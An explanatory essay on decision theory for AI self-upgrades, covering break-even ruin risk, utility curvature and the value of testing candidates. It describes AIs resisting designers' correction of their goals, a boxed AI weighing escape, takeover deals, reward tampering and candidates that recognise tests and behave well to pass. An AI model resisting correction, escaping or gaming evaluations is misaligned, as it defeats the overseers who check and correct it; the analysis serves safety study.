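# When an AI System Should Risk Upgrading Itself, and When It Should Refuse

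## What it means for a system to gamble on its own upgrade

A self-upgrade is a change that an AI system makes or accepts to its own code, tools, training procedure or weights in order to perform better. (Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine its output.) Some upgrades make a system worse, and a badly damaged system may be unable to notice or repair the damage. Whether to adopt an upgrade is therefore a problem for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

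Some self-upgrades risk much more than others. A language model that works as a coding assistant might edit its prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every task, to add a line about running the tests first. If results get worse, someone can delete the line. It might rewrite one of its tools, such as the script it uses to search for files. A bug there could hide half the files from every later task, and for a while the failures would look like ordinary mistakes. It might retrain its weights on records of its own successful work, which changes many behaviours at once, and nobody can tell which ones by inspecting the weights. Or it might design a successor system and hand over to it. The old system's goal might then be the only part of it that survives, and even the goal survives only if the handover goes well.

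The incumbent is the system before the change, and the candidate is the changed version that would replace it. It makes sense to define "self" broadly here, because a system that cannot change its own source code could still build proxy agents to run the modified computations, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change that. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this point in a 2008 conference talk, whose transcript was published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

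### AI systems that build AI systems

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. It also reports that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025.

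The speed at which models improve is a better measure of progress than the amount of code shipped. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, found Anthropic's models had been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years. METR also found that the growing use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. If both figures are right, a calendar year now brings about two years of progress on those tasks at the old rate, and AI use could account for roughly 0.8 of the extra year.

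Both figures are uncertain. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

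None of this amounts to a system choosing to alter itself. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and it wrote in June, "We are not there yet". When Claude writes code for training the next Claude, it does work the company has delegated, and the company still decides whether to replace the old model with the new one. Who decides matters because the decider's goal determines what counts as winning the gamble. A system that decided for itself would judge a candidate by whatever goal it actually had, which might differ from the company's aims.

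### Scoring the gamble

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, by the decider's own standard. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

expected utility = sum over outcomes of (probability × utility)

Suppose a system has a single goal, with a utility of 1 if it achieves the goal and 0 if it fails. The expected utility of an option is then the probability that the system succeeds if it takes that option.

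The usual argument for maximising this quantity is the expected utility theorem, which Omohundro traces to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. An agent whose choices do not fit some utility function and set of probabilities can be exploited, losing resources and gaining nothing it values in return. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person will drive in circles forever, spending time and energy without ending up better off.

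The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that arguments of this type prove less than they seem to. He observes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker may lose little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. That seems right about real systems, but expected utility is still a reasonable standard for a single large decision, where the stakes justify the effort of thinking clearly.

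The outcome to worry about is ruin, meaning that the system cannot recover and its goal is not achieved. The obvious case is a program that no longer runs. A candidate that runs well but pursues a different goal is also ruin, judged by the incumbent's goal, and it would be harder to spot. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, the goal of burning books. The agent still functions properly, but it now works against its original goal.

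Now take two imaginary systems. System A has a 70% chance of achieving its goal as it stands, and System B has a 98% chance. Either can take a leap, meaning a large change whose effects nobody has verified. If the leap works, it raises the chance of success to 99.9%. With probability 20% it ruins the system instead, and the chance of success falls to zero. The expected utility of leaping is the same for both:

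0.80 × 0.999 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.7992

The gamble takes System A from 0.70 to just under 0.80, a gain of almost ten percentage points, and System B from 0.98 to the same figure, a loss of about eighteen. The upgrade and its odds are the same for both systems, which differ only in how good they already were.

A test available before the upgrade passes 90% of good upgrades and 10% of ruinous ones. The calculation allows only one attempt, so ruin and ordinary failure both score 0. System A fails 30% of the time without any upgrade, but it might be able to try again after an ordinary failure, which it could not do after ruin.

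### Why almost any goal seems to reward self-improvement

The idea that capable machines would improve themselves is decades older than any machine that could. The British mathematician I. J. Good sketched a route to it in the early 1960s. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to that of a baby and then "the baby Newton", teach it its own construction, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. His guess for the date, in Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, was 1978. (He also remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, an early hint of the case for refusal.)

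*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) gave the classic statement of the argument a few years later. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

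This establishes that such a machine could improve on itself, but not why it would. Omohundro (2008) gives a reason in *The Basic AI Drives*. A sufficiently powerful system can change its own software and hardware. Most actions affect the world once, but a more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning improves everything the system does afterwards, so a change of this type scores very well against winning at chess or almost any other goal. Omohundro calls tendencies like self-improvement "drives", and expects them in advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

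Bostrom makes much the same argument, which he calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, including better thinking, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. He reasonably dislikes the word "drive", because people can have good reason to do something without a drive to do it, as most do when they file a tax return. By 2018, the argument was familiar enough that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter) stated in a single line that an agent becomes better at achieving its end goal by improving itself.

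The phrase "by improving itself" is a problem because it presupposes that the attempt succeeds. The system has only a candidate upgrade, which may or may not be an improvement. For Systems A and B, the one-line argument includes the 99.9% but leaves out the 20%.

Omohundro does consider failure, noting that the harms of a self-modification can last as long as its benefits. If a modification subtly changes a system's goals, the system may behave badly, by its present standards, "throughout its entire future", and he predicts that such systems will deliberate carefully and study themselves closely before changing anything. But he gives no threshold for acceptable risk. A careful system could accept a 20% risk of ruin or refuse a 1% risk, and his argument does not settle which it should do.

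Bostrom approaches the exceptions differently. He writes that an agent may forgo cognitive enhancement if it takes too much time or storage, if reliable expert advice is available, or if ignorance serves a strategic or social purpose. He cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. In all these cases, the enhancement would work but not be worth having. He comes closest to discussing an enhancement that backfires in a footnote about technology, where he concedes that a world-dominating agent unsure of its own stability might avoid developing technologies that could threaten it.

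He also describes a situation in which an agent's incentive to enhance itself would be very strong. An agent with fairly unbounded goals, in a position to become the first superintelligence, could gain the power to shape the whole future to its preferences. A bigger prize justifies a bigger risk, but an agent in that position also has the most to lose if it wrecks itself in the attempt. The argument for a universal drive towards enhancement therefore supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. Improvements that work are valuable for nearly every goal, but whether to attempt a particular one depends on the odds.

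### When an agent protects its own goal

Some failures are easier to avoid than others. An agent might recognize that a change would corrupt its goal, and so decline it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when this protection holds.

In this model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of either the agent's next policy, which is the rule by which it picks actions, or its next utility function. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the utilities of all future steps, multiplying by one more factor of γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for each later step. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

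Their running example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 no matter what happens. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values its actions, and one form of valuation gives the safe answer:

value of an action = expected [ u_now + γ × (future value, by u_now, if π_next is in charge) ]

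Here u_now is the agent's present utility function, and π_next is the policy that will actually control the agent after the change. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that reasons this way "realistic". It foresees that a future self with a constant utility function would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. Because it judges that future by games won, it leaves the command alone.

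A hedonistic agent loses this protection because it scores the future by the utility function it will have at the time, u_next, instead of its current one, u_now. Typing the command then guarantees the full 10 whatever happens on the board, and by the theorem no other plan scores higher. Afterwards the agent may care only about surviving to keep collecting its worthless score. An ignorant agent keeps u_now but predicts the future as if its present policy, π_now, would keep choosing its actions. It forecasts the same future whether or not it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.

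To outline the proof for the realistic agent, suppose that its starting policy is the best possible by its own utility function, and that it considers switching to a policy that would choose worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the switch would lower its expected total utility. It therefore keeps the old policy, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent may still make changes that are no worse by its current goal, such as a rewrite that leaves its behaviour as good as before.

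This safety also means that an agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since that leaves the utility function unchanged.

The more serious limits on applying the proof to upgrades come from its assumptions. The agent starts with an optimal policy, so a modification can at best match it, whereas System A has thirty percentage points left to gain. The agent also knows exactly what each modification does, because it selects a new policy by name and gets that policy. Everitt and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and call relaxing it an important next step. A Gödel machine, a proposed design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, would gain this knowledge through proof.

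System A has no proof and no such knowledge. It may be fully realistic, judging every future by its present goal, and still be unable to tell whether an upgrade will work or ruin it. Its realism prevents it from knowingly giving up its goal, but still allows a change with an 80% chance of serving that goal and a 20% chance of destroying any hope of it. For System A, making that change has a higher expected utility than refusing it.

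## How much risk of ruin one upgrade is worth

System A gains from the 20% leap and System B loses from it, so each has a limit on how much risk of ruin it should accept for an upgrade. This limit is the break-even ruin risk, the probability of ruin at which adopting the upgrade and refusing it have equal expected utility.

Call the incumbent's expected utility u0, the candidate's expected utility if the upgrade works u1, and the probability of ruin q. Ruin scores 0 for now. Refusing is worth u0 and adopting is worth (1 − q) × u1. The two are equal when q has the value

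q* = 1 − u0/u1

System A's limit is 1 − 0.70/0.999, or 29.9%, and System B's is 1 − 0.98/0.999, or 1.9%. A 20% risk is well below A's limit but more than ten times B's.

A better upgrade would hardly raise B's limit, which would reach only 2% even if a successful upgrade guaranteed that B achieved its goal. B's limit is low because of its adequacy, meaning how close the incumbent already comes to the best achievable result. If the best result scores 1, no upgrade can justify a ruin risk above 1 − u0. The limit can be far lower when the gain is small. An upgrade that would take A from 70% to 71% is worth a ruin risk of only 1.4%, so even a mediocre system has no reason to take a large risk for a small gain.

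### When high stakes matter

The risk of ruin that System A should accept does not depend on how important its goal is. Suppose A is trying to cure a disease instead of winning a chess tournament, and the cure is worth a million times as much. Both u0 and u1 are now a million times larger, so their ratio is the same and A's limit is still 29.9%. A would lose more if it were ruined, but it would also lose more by not upgrading, because it would then fail 30% of the time.

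Stakes do matter if ruin is worse than ordinary failure. Give ruin a utility of −L instead of 0, and the limit becomes

q* = (u1 − u0) / (u1 + L)

With L = 10, ruin is ten times as bad as success is good. A's limit falls from 29.9% to 2.7%, and B's from 1.9% to 0.17%. A much smaller penalty would be enough to stop A from taking the 20% leap: it should refuse once L is above about 0.5. (Multiplying every utility by the same factor, L included, again changes nothing.)

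The right value of L depends on what the system does after it is ruined. If it just stops running, it has failed at its goal, and L can be close to zero. If it turns against its original goal, like Omohundro's book-lover turned book-burner, it goes on damaging that goal for as long as it runs, so L is large. L also depends on who decides. A system that cares only about its task might set L to 0 and accept a risk of up to 29.9%, while its developer, who also has to consider customers and bystanders, might set L to 10 and accept no more than 2.7%.

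All of this takes q as known, which for a really new kind of upgrade it may not be.

### Linear, logarithmic and bounded utility

Systems A and B either achieve their goals or fail, but many goals can be achieved to different degrees. Suppose a system produces 1,000 units of something it values. A successful upgrade would multiply its output by ten, and ruin would cut it to one unit. How much risk the system should accept depends on how its utility rises with output, which economists call the curvature of the utility function.

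Under linear utility, every extra unit of output is worth the same, while under logarithmic utility, every doubling of output is worth the same. Bounded utility has an upper limit. The example here is u = 1 − e^(−x/1000), where x is output and u can approach 1 but never reach it.

| Utility | Break-even ruin risk, starting from 1,000 units | Starting from 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 90% |
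| Logarithmic | 25% | 20% |
| Bounded | 37% | 0.005% |

The highest risk of ruin the linear agent will accept depends only on how many times the upgrade multiplies its output. Even if it already had a trillion units, it would accept a 99.9% chance of losing nearly all of them for a thousandfold increase. If its possible output has no ceiling, it can never be close to the best achievable result, so it may never count itself adequate. This is the agent to worry about in Bostrom's account of fairly unbounded goals. A physical limit on output would eventually make it cautious, but perhaps only after many gambles.

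The logarithmic agent becomes more careful as it grows, though slowly, and a large enough multiple can still tempt it into almost any risk. It is a special case in one respect. If ruin left it with exactly nothing, its utility would be minus infinity, and it would refuse any risk at all. (Logarithmic utility also underlies Kelly betting, a rule for sizing repeated bets.)

The bounded agent accepts more risk than the logarithmic one at first, but at 10,000 units it already has 99.995% of the utility it could ever get, so no upgrade is worth much to it.

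### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) studies a gamble of the same form, asking how much risk of extinction humanity should accept from AI in return for faster economic growth.

In his simplest version, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and each year of using it carries a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. After T years consumption is e^(gT) times as high, and the probability that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Death has a utility of 0. One more year of AI therefore costs δ × u(c) in expected utility, where c is consumption, and gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. Society should keep going until the two are equal:

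u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. How quickly this happens depends on a curvature parameter, γ, which is unrelated to the discount factor in Everitt and colleagues' model. Utility is logarithmic when γ = 1 and bounded when γ > 1.

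Suppose growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year, so g/δ is 10. With logarithmic utility, society should use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, and society should not start in either case. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". The results are not much use as advice, since doubling the annual risk can change the answer from 40 years to none, but they clearly show that society should stop sooner when utility is more curved.

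His second version replaces the annual risk with a single risk taken at the start. Society should go ahead if that risk is below 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI), which is the break-even formula again. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction for three things AI might offer.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
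|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain annihilation, a result Jones finds unappealing. At γ = 2, infinite consumption is worth only slightly more than 10% growth, because utility has a ceiling and people are already close to it. Halving the death rate is worth far more. Jones writes that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", so a gain in survival does not lose value the way extra consumption does.

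Much of this applies to a single agent. Population size and society's discount rate cancel out of the simple version, as the stakes did for System A. The mortality result explains why A can accept so much risk. A gains a higher probability of success, which is in the same units as the probability of ruin. A system that wanted an upgrade only to make more of something it already had plenty of would resemble Jones's rich society.

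Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, since there is more future to lose. If the death rate also halves, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. By analogy, a long-lived system might take a large one-time risk for an upgrade that made it less likely to break down in each later year.

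Jones's numbers can't be applied to an AI, because he gets the value of life from what people will pay to avoid danger, and nobody has an equivalent figure for an AI. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, though he acknowledges that many would think extinction worse. Counting it as worse would have the same effect as a positive L and lower every figure in the table. He leaves out safety research and delay, either of which might reduce the risk before anyone has to take it.

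### Would an advanced AI maximise expected utility?

A break-even risk can be used to predict an AI's choices only if the AI behaves roughly like an expected utility maximiser. The usual argument that it will extends Omohundro's argument about the traveller who drives in circles. Developers and markets select for competent systems, and exploitable preferences make a system less competent, so advanced AI should end up without such preferences.

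This argument has a weakness that matters for upgrades. The expected utility theorem requires an agent's preferences to satisfy several conditions, including continuity. Suppose an agent prefers a successful upgrade to staying as it is, and prefers staying as it is to ruin. Continuity means that it would accept some nonzero risk of ruin for a chance at the upgrade. An agent without continuity might refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk for any upgrade, which makes its break-even risk zero. But nobody can draw it into a series of trades that leaves it where it started with less money. At worst, someone could charge it a penny to remove a minuscule danger, and it would be getting something it wants. So the exploitation argument does not rule out a competent AI that refuses every risky upgrade.

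Consistency also has drawbacks. No computer can calculate exact expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world, and the effort might be more useful for learning about the world. Company boards that decide by majority vote can end up with circular preferences, and many still do well. It seems right that an AI could approximate expected utility maximisation in situations that are common, or where others are likely to exploit it, but a major self-upgrade may not be either kind of situation.

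The theorem is also uninformative on its own, because for any behaviour, there is a utility function that fits it. For example, a system that always refuses upgrades could be maximising a utility function that rewards refusing. To predict what a system will do, we need to know what it values and how its utility rises as it gets more of those things.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how language models weigh risk, by offering them a choice between a gamble and a sure payment. In one test, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, and the sure payment varied from 5 to 15. The gamble's expected value was 10 tokens, so a model that valued it at well under 10 was risk-averse. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 put it at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the paper counts as risk-neutral. Newer models also gave more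 consistent answers, apparently because they were more likely to work out the expected value and choose accordingly.

Anthropic's recent models were exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and its choices depended more on what the gamble was about. Opus 5.5 was more risk-averse still and often refused to choose. Capable models therefore need not become risk-neutral. The results are at best suggestive for self-upgrades, because Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, not small chances of disaster. They also caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts for itself.

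### Making AIs risk-averse

If the curvature of an AI's utility function matters this much, developers might try to choose it. Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, starts with a young AI that is stuck in a box and estimates that it has an 80% chance of escaping successfully. An AI with linear utility and little to lose would try to escape, whereas one that already had most of the utility it could get would stay in the box.

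*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) develops the idea in detail, proposing that developers train AIs for which money and computing power have diminishing value, and then pay them to cooperate. This is meant as a second line of defence in case an AI turns out to have the wrong goals. If such an AI instead had linear utility and a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would cooperate only if people offered it more than half the universe.

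One recommended utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), which is bounded, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI's attitude to a given gamble does not change as it gets richer. Suppose a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing, and it thinks people are only 51% likely to pay what they promise. A promise of $394, or about 10 cents a day, is then enough to make it cooperate.

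An AI that has $394 for certain has a utility of 0.98, the same as System B. If it could gamble that money to gain the whole universe, it would break even at a 1.9% chance of losing. The proposal is about takeover, but an AI with these preferences should also refuse a dangerous upgrade whose main benefit was greater wealth or power.

Thornley and MacAskill discuss most of the objections to this approach. A powerful enough AI might be almost certain that a takeover would succeed, so accepting a payment would be no safer than attempting one. They concede this, and hope that weaker AIs will cooperate in preparing for stronger ones. An AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 with near certainty instead of waiting for a larger payment that might not come. An AI that is risk-averse about human welfare might disobey instructions that slightly raise the chance of a terrible future, or do something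 much more drastic to prevent such a future. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this type of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

A sophisticated AI might also decide that its preferences are silly, because it would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill agree that this seems unwise, but they see nothing that would push the AI to change. It still maximises expected utility, so nobody can exploit it by the usual tricks. Many risk-averse agents would accept a long series of good gambles even though they would refuse each one alone, and this might lead them to abandon their caution. But an agent with constant absolute risk aversion that rejects each of a set of independent gambles also rejects the whole set.

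The hardest problem is giving the AI the preference. Developers can train on small gambles, but nobody can safely train on a real opportunity to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained small models to be cautious at low stakes, then tested them at astronomically high ones. The main model chose the safe option 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the best methods. Zhang and colleagues accept that this is too unreliable for a failsafe.

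In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead described the desired character in statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as if those statements were always in their prompts. On tests that changed the format of the decision, the best versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked gambles. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. Training also had an unintended effect on all four models, making them more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

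Both experimental papers share an author, Thornley, so independent replication would be valuable. Training can also overshoot. When the larger Gemma model was given gambles close to the point where it should have been indifferent, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. System B would lose little from this habit, but System A would turn down an upgrade worth the risk.

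## How much testing to pay for before deciding

Systems A and B could test the leap before deciding on it, using the test that passes 90% of good upgrades and 10% of ruinous ones. What the test is worth depends on its value of information, the gain in expected utility from learning something before deciding:

value of a test = expected utility of deciding after the result − expected utility of deciding now

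A test is worth paying for if it is expected to improve the decision by more than the test costs. A result that would never change the decision has no value for this purpose, however informative it is.

### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

In 1967, I. J. Good published a three-page proof that the value of free evidence is never negative. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse might have one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why the second is a better guide to betting if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had all worked out versions of the answer before Good.

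In the proof, P(k) is the probability of result k, and EU(a | k) is the expected utility of act a given that result.

deciding now: max over a of [ sum over k of P(k) × EU(a | k) ]

deciding afterwards: sum over k of [ P(k) × max over a of EU(a | k) ]

Someone who waits for the test result can pick the best act for each result, while someone who decides now must pick one act for all of them. The person who waits can still pick the same act every time, so the expected value of their choice is at least as high. It is equal only if a single act is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise national income, which will do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state separately as by choosing one for the whole country.

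The theorem requires the evidence to be free, meaning that gathering it takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunities. Gathering it also must not affect the outcome. Giving a candidate live network access to test whether it is safe breaks this condition, because the test itself might cause the disaster. The agent must maximise expected utility, update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and be certain that it will still do both after seeing the result. Its probabilities must also be precise. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise ones.

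Other conditions are easier to miss. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would rather not learn the villain's name first because it would spoil the novel. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so looking suggests that the position is even when it is odd. Looking is misleading in the same way wherever the hand is, so someone about to bet on odd or even should refuse to look.

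Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the clock example depends on a disputed view of what people learn from a blurry observation. A test that has only two results, pass or fail, avoids this problem, so Good's theorem should apply to A and B if they know how accurate their test is.

### What the test is worth to A and B

Out of 1,000 upgrades like this one, 800 would work and 200 would be ruinous. The test passes 720 of the good ones and 20 of the ruinous ones. The risk of ruin is therefore 2.7% (20/740) among upgrades that pass and 69% (180/260) among those that fail.

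System A should therefore leap after a pass and stay as it is after a fail:

0.72 × 0.999 + 0.26 × 0.70 = 0.901

Without the test, A would still leap and have an expected utility of 0.799, so the test is worth 0.102. That is slightly more than A gains from leaping without a test. A perfect test would be worth 0.14, which is the most any test of the upgrade can be worth. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) call this maximum the expected value of perfect information in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*.

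System B would refuse the leap without a test or after a failed one. It would also refuse after a pass, because the 2.7% risk of ruin is still above its limit of 1.9%. Leaping would then give it an expected utility of 0.972, compared with 0.98 for staying as it is. Since B refuses whatever the result, the test has no value to it, even though a pass cuts the risk to about a seventh of what it was.

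Now suppose there is a second test, equally accurate, whose errors are independent of the first test's. Out of the 1,000 leaps, 648 good ones and 2 ruinous ones pass both tests, which leaves a risk of 0.31%. B should now leap if it gets two passes:

0.648 × 0.999 + 0.35 × 0.98 = 0.990

The two tests together are worth 0.010 to B, about two-thirds of the value of a perfect test. To A, the first test is worth 0.102, and the second adds only 0.009.

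A second test is useful to A only after a fail, and to B only after a pass. If A's upgrade passes the first test, A will go ahead even if the upgrade fails the second, because one pass and one fail cancel out and return the risk to 20%. So neither system should commit to both tests in advance.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove a general version of this. One source of information can reduce the value of another only if some of its results would change the decision on their own, as with A's first test. Otherwise, it never reduces the other source's value and may increase it. In one of their examples, a source that is worthless on its own raises the value of another by a quarter, because it usually makes one possibility less likely, and the other source is good at resolving most of the uncertainty that remains.

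### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The table shows the value of a single test at different levels of accuracy. Here, a 70% accurate test passes 70% of good upgrades and fails 70% of ruinous ones.

| Accuracy | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.026 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.064 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.102 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.121 | 0.005 |
| 99% | 0.136 | 0.013 |
| 100% | 0.140 | 0.015 |

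The test has no value to A unless it is at least 63% accurate, or to B unless it is at least 93% accurate. Below those levels, the result shifts the probability of ruin, but not enough to cross the system's limit.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result like this in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain that under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If more information is eventually useful, its value must therefore show increasing returns over some range. As a result, people will not buy small quantities of information, and demand for it can jump as its price falls. B should pay for a very good test or for none, because spending half the budget to raise a test's accuracy from 60% to 80% would gain it nothing.

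The conditions matter because even a weak hint can help a decider who is exactly indifferent between leaping and staying. A system with a 79.92% chance of success if it stays would be indifferent, since leaping offers the same chance.

Rare but conclusive evidence is another exception. Suppose a program looks for a proof that an upgrade is safe, finds one for 1% of good upgrades, and never finds one for a ruinous upgrade. B would upgrade if it got a proof, so the program is worth 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.019, or about 0.00015, which is tiny but more than B gets from the 90% accurate test. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that the Radner–Stiglitz result depends on how one measures the amount of information. If the decider can choose the most useful form for any given amount, even the first small amount has positive value. So a system close to its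 best achievable result should prefer a small chance of strong evidence to the certainty of weak evidence.

### High stakes are a reason to test

Multiplying every utility by the same factor doesn't change the break-even ruin risk, but it multiplies the value of a test by that factor. If the test's cost stays fixed, high enough stakes can make the test worth running.

Suppose a test costs $50,000. If success is worth $100,000 to A, the test is worth only about $10,000, and A should upgrade without it. If success is worth $1 million, the test is worth $102,000, and A should buy it. A should start testing when success is worth about $490,000. B should start when success is worth about $8.4 million, if it runs the second test only after a pass on the first.

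Jackson and colleagues describe the same calculation for medical research. They multiply the expected benefit of a study per person by the number of people the decision will affect, then compare the total with the cost of the study. For an AI upgrade, one could multiply the expected benefit of testing per task by the number of tasks the upgraded system will perform. An upgrade to a coding assistant with a million users can justify tests that would be far too expensive for a program with one user. In *Informational Economies of Scale*, Wilson (1975) found that better information also justifies operating at a larger scale, which in turn justifies buying better information.

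This argument has two limits. A test that would never change the decision has no value however high the stakes, so one 90% accurate test is worth nothing to B even if success is worth a trillion dollars. Some costs of testing also grow with the stakes. For example, a month's delay costs more when the project is more valuable.

A developer who counts ruin as worse than ordinary failure should pay less for one mediocre test and more for a thorough set of tests. If A's developer counts ruin as ten times as bad as success is good, it accepts a risk of at most 2.72%. Passing one test leaves a risk of 2.70%, just under that limit, so the test is worth only 0.001. But two independent tests are worth 0.17, compared with 0.11 when ruin counts the same as ordinary failure.

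### When the tests make the same mistakes

B's case for upgrading depends on the second test catching most of the ruinous upgrades that the first one missed, which may not happen. If the same team writes both tests from the same list of dangers, both will probably miss any danger that isn't on the list.

Suppose a ruinous upgrade that passes the first test has a 50% chance of passing the second, instead of 10%, while good upgrades still pass each test independently. The risk after two passes is then 1.5% instead of 0.31%. B should still leap, but the pair of tests is worth 0.0025, about a quarter of its value with independent errors. If that chance is above 63% instead of 50%, B should not leap even after two passes, and the tests are worth nothing.

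B does worse if it wrongly believes that the errors are independent. In the extreme case, every ruinous upgrade that passes the first test also passes the second. The true risk after two passes is 3.0%, but B thinks it is 0.31% and upgrades. Its expected utility falls from 0.98 to 0.973, so it would have been better off without any tests. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which concerns expected utility calculated from the agent's own probabilities. If those are wrong, testing can still lower the agent's true expected utility.

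If B knows about the correlation, the second test can do no harm beyond its cost, but it may add no information. B would do better to spend the money on a different kind of test, such as inspecting the candidate's code or weights after testing its behaviour.

### Candidates that recognise a test

A candidate might also behave well because it recognises that someone is testing it. A candidate with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well during the test, since it must pass to replace the incumbent.

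Suppose half of all ruinous candidates recognise the test and behave well enough to pass, while the other half still pass 10% of the time. The risk of ruin after a pass rises from 2.7% to 13%, and the value of the test to A falls from 0.102 to 0.039. If all ruinous candidates recognise the test, only good upgrades fail it, so a fail proves that the upgrade is safe. If A didn't know this and still trusted the test, it would turn down some good upgrades and accept every ruinous one. Its expected utility would be 0.775, lower than if it had upgraded without testing.

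B is much more vulnerable to ruinous candidates that can recognise tests and pass them. If just over 5% of ruinous candidates can do this, two passes are no longer enough. Above about 6%, no number of passes in a row is enough, because good upgrades sometimes fail a test and these candidates never do. A record with one failure can then be more reassuring than a perfect one. With a share of 10% and four independent tests, the risk of ruin is 3.7% after four passes but only 0.3% after three passes and one failure. B could upgrade in the second case, unless the candidate might have failed one test on purpose.

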